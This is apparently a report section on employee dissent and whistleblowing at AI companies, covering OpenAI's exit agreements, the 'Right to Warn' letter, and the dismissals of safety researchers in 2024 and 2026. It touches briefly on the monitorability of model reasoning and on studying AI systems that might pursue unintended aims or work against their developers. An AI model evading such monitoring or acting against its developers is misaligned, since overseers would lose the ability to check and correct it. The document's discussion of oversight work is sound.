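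Because some refusals happen quietly, staff may have more or less influence than they appear to. If managers routinely let objectors move, many people may be refusing successfully without a dispute. But their replacements may do the work just as well, and a team that loses its objectors one at a time becomes less likely to protest later. The pending contractor bills would protect only people who refuse an unlawful order, so most of these employees depend on a sympathetic manager and have good reason to keep the arrangement quiet. A company could publish how many staff asked to leave a government project and how many it moved, without naming anyone, but none of the companies in these cases is known to do so.

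## Cases of staff raising safety concerns

Safety cases are harder to interpret than protests against military contracts, where both sides usually agree on what the protest is about. A company that dismisses someone who has raised a safety concern usually gives a different reason, such as a leak, and outsiders rarely see the evidence. Most of the well-documented cases come from OpenAI. This may be because more has gone wrong there, or because its staff talk more and attract more reporters.

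### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024. He had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a release that banned them for life from criticising the company and forbade them to reveal that the agreement existed. It had paid them partly in "profit participation units", which work much like shares. Anyone who didn't sign within 60 days could lose units they had already earned. OpenAI also controlled access to the annual sales where former staff could turn their units into cash, so even those who signed had reason to stay on good terms with it.

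Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he was certain he would lose about $1.7 million, roughly 85% of his family's wealth, and would gain only the freedom to speak. The engineer in the earlier decision model had a similar amount at stake but only a 40% chance of losing it.

The news site Vox revealed the terms on 17 May 2024. Altman wrote the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned units, and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the clause. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back units. His signature doesn't settle whether he knew about the clause, because chief executives don't read every clause they sign. On 23 May OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their units, and Kokotajlo kept his equity. The company also released most former staff from the ban on criticism.

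Press exposure led OpenAI to change the terms within a week. The complaint to the SEC became public only in July, and five senators wrote to Altman the same month with questions about the agreements and the company's safety work. In early August, Altman publicly confirmed that OpenAI had voided the terms for current and former staff. The senators therefore helped secure a commitment that would be awkward to reverse, but they did not cause the change. It is unclear whether the SEC ever acted on the complaint.

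Whistleblower law would have given Daniel Kokotajlo little protection, because he was not reporting a crime. He could more easily have challenged OpenAI's exit agreement, since the SEC bars companies from impeding reports to the agency.

Anthropic acknowledged in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements also contained non-disparagement clauses, and said it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

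### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, 12 days after OpenAI released its former staff, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was not enough because it focuses on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

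- The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or retaliate by withholding earned pay or shares.
- It will give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to take concerns about risks to the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
- It will support open criticism, and let staff raise such concerns with the public as well as with those bodies, provided that they protect trade secrets.
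- It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

OpenAI has largely accepted the principle on agreements. It has only partly met the request for a safe channel, because its anonymous line goes to the Compliance team instead of the board or an independent organisation. It rejects the principle on publishing confidential information and bans leaks to the media. Companies were always likely to resist that principle, because an employee who loses an argument may sincerely believe that the process has failed.

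Six of the 13 people who signed the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter did so anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. A current Google DeepMind employee signed by name. The sample is tiny, but it shows what people did when they could choose whether to give their names, which is better evidence about fear than a critic's description of the mood in the office.

Another signer, Jacob Hilton, accepted the exit agreement when he left OpenAI in 2023. After he was released from it, he said he had accepted it only to keep his equity. The contract had kept him silent, and he began to criticise the company's handling of dissent almost as soon as he was free to.

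William Saunders, who also signed, testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2024. He said there were long periods when security weaknesses would have let him or hundreds of other engineers at OpenAI steal its most advanced systems. By then he could speak publicly without putting his shares at risk.

Kokotajlo estimated that nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left by August 2024 (Fortune, 2024). He also described a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about AGI's risks. Former colleagues can count departures reasonably well, but they can't be sure why people left. Some left after Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team working on controlling superhuman AI, resigned in May, and rival companies were hiring. Kokotajlo was also a critic who had left months earlier, so his account of the later mood was second-hand.

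### Leopold Aschenbrenner

OpenAI fired researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 for allegedly leaking confidential information. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*, relaying a report in The Information, also describes an internal power struggle. Aschenbrenner was an ally of Sutskever, who had joined the failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023.

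Most of the public detail comes from an interview Aschenbrenner gave that June. He said he had written a memo warning that OpenAI needed to protect its trained models and research secrets from espionage, especially by the Chinese Communist Party. After a major security incident, he shared the memo with members of the board. By Aschenbrenner's account, as summarised in *OpenAI #8* by the blogger thezvi, who sides with him, the human resources department called his worry racist and unconstructive and gave him an official warning for going to the board.

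He said OpenAI later dismissed him over a different document, which contained ideas about future safety measures and which he had sent to three outside researchers for comment. He said he had removed anything sensitive and that such exchanges were normal at the time. The company objected to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He also said OpenAI had told him the security memo was a major reason it dismissed him instead of giving him another warning.

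An OpenAI spokeswoman told The New York Times that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure, and that the company had dealt with the incident and informed the board before he joined.

Both accounts may be partly true. Aschenbrenner did send a document outside the company, and managers may have been less forgiving because of the memo. California law allows for mixed motives, so his main difficulty would have been showing that the law protected the memo. Weak security does not necessarily break a law. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fit his case better than it would fit the others described here, because it covers such security lapses and board members would probably count as people with authority to act.

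### A dismissal and two resignations in early 2026

In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica. The company said it fired her for sex discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". Both accounts come from a Wall Street Journal report, as summarised by the radio station KFGO.

Public evidence does not establish the cause. An employer has to act on a credible discrimination complaint, even one against an internal critic, and publishing the evidence could harm the colleague who complained. That confidentiality also means an employer that wanted to remove a critic could use such a complaint with little fear of outside scrutiny. SB 53's protection would almost certainly not have covered her objection, because erotica falls far outside the law's definition of a catastrophic risk. Section 1102.5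 might have covered it if she had warned that the plan would break a law, such as one protecting children.

In February the researcher Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI after two years, citing "deep reservations" about advertising in ChatGPT. She wrote in The New York Times that people tell the chatbot about their illnesses, relationships and beliefs, and that advertising based on these conversations could manipulate them. The same week Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, published a resignation letter. He wrote that the world was "in peril" and that he had often seen how hard it was for people to let their values govern their actions, but he did not accuse Anthropic of any particular breach.

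Hitzig and Sharma both resigned and made their concerns public, so protection from dismissal did not help them. But under OpenAI's old exit terms, Hitzig might have lost her vested equity for publishing her essay. The change in those terms probably helped her more than any whistleblower statute could have.

KFGO grouped Hitzig and the executive with an OpenAI engineer who wrote online that he finally felt "the existential threat that AI is posing". The engineer was worried about AI in general. Lists of "alarm bells" at AI companies often include such remarks alongside objections to an employer's conduct, which makes dissent look more common than it is.

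### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

The two OpenAI employees who warned about poor monitoring before the July attack raised their concerns internally, as companies say they prefer, and reached people who could act. Executives are accused of putting the release schedule first, but not of punishing anyone.

Members of Congress asked OpenAI about its security before they knew of the warnings. On 10 August, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, led dozens of members in asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent security lapses. Both companies replied, but neither was as transparent as the members had asked, according to Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026).

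OpenAI's 31 August reply to questions from dozens of elected representatives did not mention the two employees' warnings. Lawmakers later complained about the omission in a letter that cited The New York Times for the warnings, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). A letter from members of Congress is only a request, so the company could choose what to disclose. A committee with a subpoena could have demanded internal emails about monitoring, including ones it did not know existed.

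It is uncertain whether the law would have protected the two employees if OpenAI had punished them. A warning that nobody was properly monitoring the tests might seem too general to meet SB 53's threshold for a catastrophic risk. But if OpenAI had promised in its published safety framework to monitor those tests, section 1102.5 would have applied. Employees writing such an email would be wise to cite the part of the framework they think the company is violating.

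### Jacob Coxon's resignation

In his post on leaving Anthropic in September 2026, Coxon mostly warned about the race between AI companies, and focused less on reporting wrongdoing at one of them. He addressed the post to the public, and it drew responses in Congress and at the New York City Council. By early October he had repeated the warning in testimony, and CBS News had called him a whistleblower in its coverage.

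US law would have given Coxon little protection if he had published the same post while still employed, because whistleblower statutes do not cover disclosures to the public. By resigning first, he took away Anthropic's main means of punishing him. The two colleagues who confirmed parts of his account, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, did so while still employed. Section 1102.5 also protects employees who testify at a public body's hearing, but only if they reasonably believe that their information reveals a violation of law, so it would not cover testimony that a lawful race is reckless.

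Interest from officials gave Coxon a larger audience, but it is less clear whether it changed anything at Anthropic. A city council has little power over how a company in San Francisco trains its models, although it can set conditions on the AI that the city buys. Congress can regulate training but has not passed a law to do so.

### The dismissal of Korbak, Balesni and Wang

On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. The first version of the story did not name them, but a later version cited anonymous sources and identified them as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). The three deny having told the press about their dismissal.

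Korbak studied ways to monitor models' reasoning and was the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit evaluator, during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Balesni, who also worked on that investigation, evaluated whether models pursue unintended aims. Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute, and at OpenAI she co-led work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. The underlying technical dispute is whether companies should avoid new model designs that would make a model's reasoning harder for people to read and check.

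OpenAI first said it had parted ways with the three for "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Its investigation found that they had mishandled information outside company procedures, "breaking the trust essential to our work". On 9 October the company added that the policies were clear and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) noted that OpenAI did not specify what each person had done.

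The researchers had replied the day before in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and they and their supporters gave more detail elsewhere. OpenAI has said little about individuals, so the middle column of the table also relies on the researchers' accounts.

| Researcher | Apparent complaint | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still developing during the investigation |
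| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He was working on commitments between companies with the knowledge of directors and executives, consulted his managers, and removed sensitive details before sharing material |
| Wang | Opening a sensitive email in an executive's account | She had permission to use the account for recruiting, had asked for her access to end, opened the email by accident and reported it within minutes |

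OpenAI's general statement covers three different situations. Wang's case concerns access to information, and she says no outsider was involved. Korbak's depends on what the rules were at the time. OpenAI calls its policies clear, but Korbak and colleagues say the company was writing the relevant ones "in real time" because the investigation had no precedent. OpenAI could support its position by publishing the rules it gave staff for dealing with METR, which it could do without revealing secrets about its models.

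In Balesni's case, both sides seem to accept that he shared some material. They disagree about whether what remained after his edits was confidential, and perhaps about who had to approve it. His messages to managers could help settle this. Executives' support for the project as a whole would not prove that they had approved each document.

The three also deny being the source for an article in The Information about supposed new model designs that would be harder to monitor. They say the article damaged their attempts to get companies to agree on limits. They had heard a rumour that they shared a memo meant for the board, but say OpenAI never raised this with them, so they had no chance to respond.

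### The Signal chats

OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones before dismissing them. According to Constantin's description of the House Democrats' letter, it found that disappearing messages were turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. Greenblatt worked at the time for Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of AI systems that might work against their developers. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that OpenAI suspected the researchers of leaking model designs to an outside expert.

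Using disappearing messages is ambiguous evidence of leaking a design, because a careful researcher would also want to use them if they worried that a stolen phone could expose a conversation about security. Once the messages are gone, OpenAI and the researchers may both be unable to prove whether the chats contained secrets. In a retaliation case, this would probably hurt OpenAI more, because the burden of proof would shift to the company once the researchers had linked a protected report to their dismissal. OpenAI might still succeed by showing that using disappearing messages broke a company rule about keeping work messages.

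Searching a personal phone is unusual, and staff may find it more frightening than the dismissals. California generally bars employers from demanding access to workers' personal messages unless the employer reasonably believes the messages are relevant to a misconduct investigation. It is not publicly known whether the three agreed to the search or what OpenAI told them would happen if they refused.

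OpenAI had reasons to be alarmed. Free Press Journal reports that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer for allegedly planting a listening device in a room where executives met. Details of a new model design would be valuable to rivals and foreign governments, whatever the leaker's motive. A company that excused leaks by its safety staff would find it hard to enforce its rules on anyone else. OpenAI may also be withholding details of the dismissals to protect the same secrets, or because it expects a lawsuit.

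Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026) says the three researchers fought to keep the workings of AI systems visible and to let outsiders examine them. Even if this is true, it does not show why OpenAI dismissed them. Balesni wrote that he believes the company fired them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". He knows what he worked on and what managers told him, but he can only infer their motive.

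### Legal protection for the three

The three assessed risks as part of their jobs, so SB 53 probably covers them. Their conversations with METR and Redwood Research are harder to bring under the law's protection, because both are private organisations. OpenAI had itself brought in METR, which may help Korbak argue that he was authorised to speak to it, but an employer's authorisation does not make a conversation a protected disclosure.

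Reports made inside OpenAI offer a better basis for a claim. Balesni says he discussed the loss of monitorability with directors and executives. Those discussions could support a claim if he told one of them that a planned model posed a specific and catastrophic danger, or would break the company's published framework. A general argument that the industry should avoid certain designs probably would not be enough. Wang would need to identify a report of her own, because disclosing an accidental click is not a warning about public safety.

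The researchers would have had a much stronger claim to legal protection if they had reported the Hugging Face attack to California's Attorney General. They had taken part in OpenAI's own investigation and knew more about the incident than most officials could. Their open letter mentions no such report. They seem to have thought of talking to evaluators as part of their ordinary work, not as whistleblowing, so they would have had little reason to check whom they could lawfully tell.

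### Reactions from campaigners and Congress

Campaigners reacted before any of the researchers had given a public account. On the day the news broke, Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026) quoted a campaigner who accused Altman of "allegedly firing the very people hired to keep us safe". Koch and two co-authors, who also write as advocates for AI whistleblowers, later argued that OpenAI had promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for doing so.

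The contrast with the September accord is real but less damning than it sounds, because a company can promise an auditor access and still decide which documents the auditor sees and who sends them. The criticism is strongest for Korbak, whose assigned work was to deal with an evaluator. It is weaker for chats with a researcher at another organisation, and it hardly applies to Wang.

The researchers sent their letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two of its advisory bodies. They asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to set out clearly how staff may work with external organisations. They also asked OpenAI to circulate the letter internally. The request for clear rules is the most useful in the short term, and OpenAI could grant it without conceding anything about the dismissals.

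On 29 October Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman about the firing of what they called "apparent whistleblowers". They asked 11 sets of questions, including what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. The lawmakers said OpenAI had paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, and they wanted the pause to continue until there was independent oversight.

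The lawmakers also asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. OpenAI could hardly make this promise without limits, because it might protect someone who published a complete model design as a warning. A promise that listed approved evaluators and the subjects staff may discuss with them would be easier for OpenAI to keep and for employees to rely on.

The letter set a deadline of 13 November for answers. It is unclear whether OpenAI answered, whether the three have brought a legal claim, or whether the company has changed its rules on outside contacts. Employees usually have up to three years to sue under section 1102.5, so the lack of a known lawsuit would not mean much so soon. A lawsuit could reveal more than the letter, since a court can order a company to hand over documents and its managers to testify. The two sides could also settle on terms that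 keep the evidence private.

### Leaks as a reason for dismissal

OpenAI's reason for dismissing the three in 2026 closely resembles its reason for dismissing Aschenbrenner in 2024. In 2021, Google gave a similar reason for dismissing Margaret Mitchell, who led its AI ethics research and had criticised its treatment of her colleague Timnit Gebru. It said she had moved confidential documents out of the company.

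Companies may be using information rules as a pretext for acting against staff who raise safety concerns, since nearly everyone breaks these rules at some point and managers can choose whom to investigate. But safety researchers have more reason than most engineers to talk to outsiders, because much of the expertise in their field is at nonprofits and universities, so they would break the rules more often even if every company enforced them fairly. To tell these explanations apart, an investigator would need to know how the company treated other staff who shared similar material, for example to recruit someone or win a customer, and no company has published that comparison.

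The table shows who received the concern in the main cases and what difference law and public bodies made.

| Case | Who received the concern | Legal protection | Effect of a public body's interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, 2024 | The public | Little, although an SEC rule limited the agreement | Senators helped to secure a public commitment after OpenAI had changed its terms |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Members of the board | Probably none | None known |
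| OpenAI safety executive, January 2026 | People inside OpenAI | Probably none | None known |
| Two OpenAI employees, 2026 | Top executives | Possible, if the framework promised monitoring | OpenAI's answer to lawmakers left out the warnings |
| Coxon, September 2026 | The public | None for the post | A larger audience |
| Korbak, Balesni and Wang, October 2026 | Managers, directors and outside organisations | Possible for internal reports only | Unclear |

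No public body is known to have protected someone's job in any of these cases. Officials mostly became interested after the person had left, when they could demand explanations but could no longer prevent the dismissal.

### Evidence of a chilling effect

Korbak and colleagues write that their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to speak. They may well have heard this from friends at the company, but they had been gone for only a week and had an obvious interest in making the claim. OpenAI denies that it punished anyone for speaking out, but this does not address whether their former colleagues are afraid.

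No public evidence yet shows how behaviour at OpenAI changed after 1 October. Useful signs would include a fall in reports to the company's anonymous line, or in the number of staff willing to talk to evaluators without a manager present. The 394 OpenAI signatures on the "Pacing the Frontier" statement in July are a weak baseline, because signing it carried little risk. Counting the staff who sign a less popular letter would be a fairer test of their courage.

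Hilton's statement and the anonymous signatures of 2024 show that fear of losing money or a job kept some people from speaking openly. In September 2026, however, Hubinger and Marks backed Coxon under their own names while still employed at Anthropic. Established researchers like them can find other work more easily than most colleagues, so their example may not reassure a junior engineer on a sponsored visa.

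OpenAI's history also suggests that a chilling effect can fade. The company dismissed Aschenbrenner in 2024 for sending a document to outside researchers, yet the three researchers say close contact with outside organisations was an accepted part of working there until late September 2026. Either the first dismissal frightened few people, or the fear wore off within about two years. People could remember the later dismissals for longer, because those involved three people at once, a reported search of personal phones and far more publicity.
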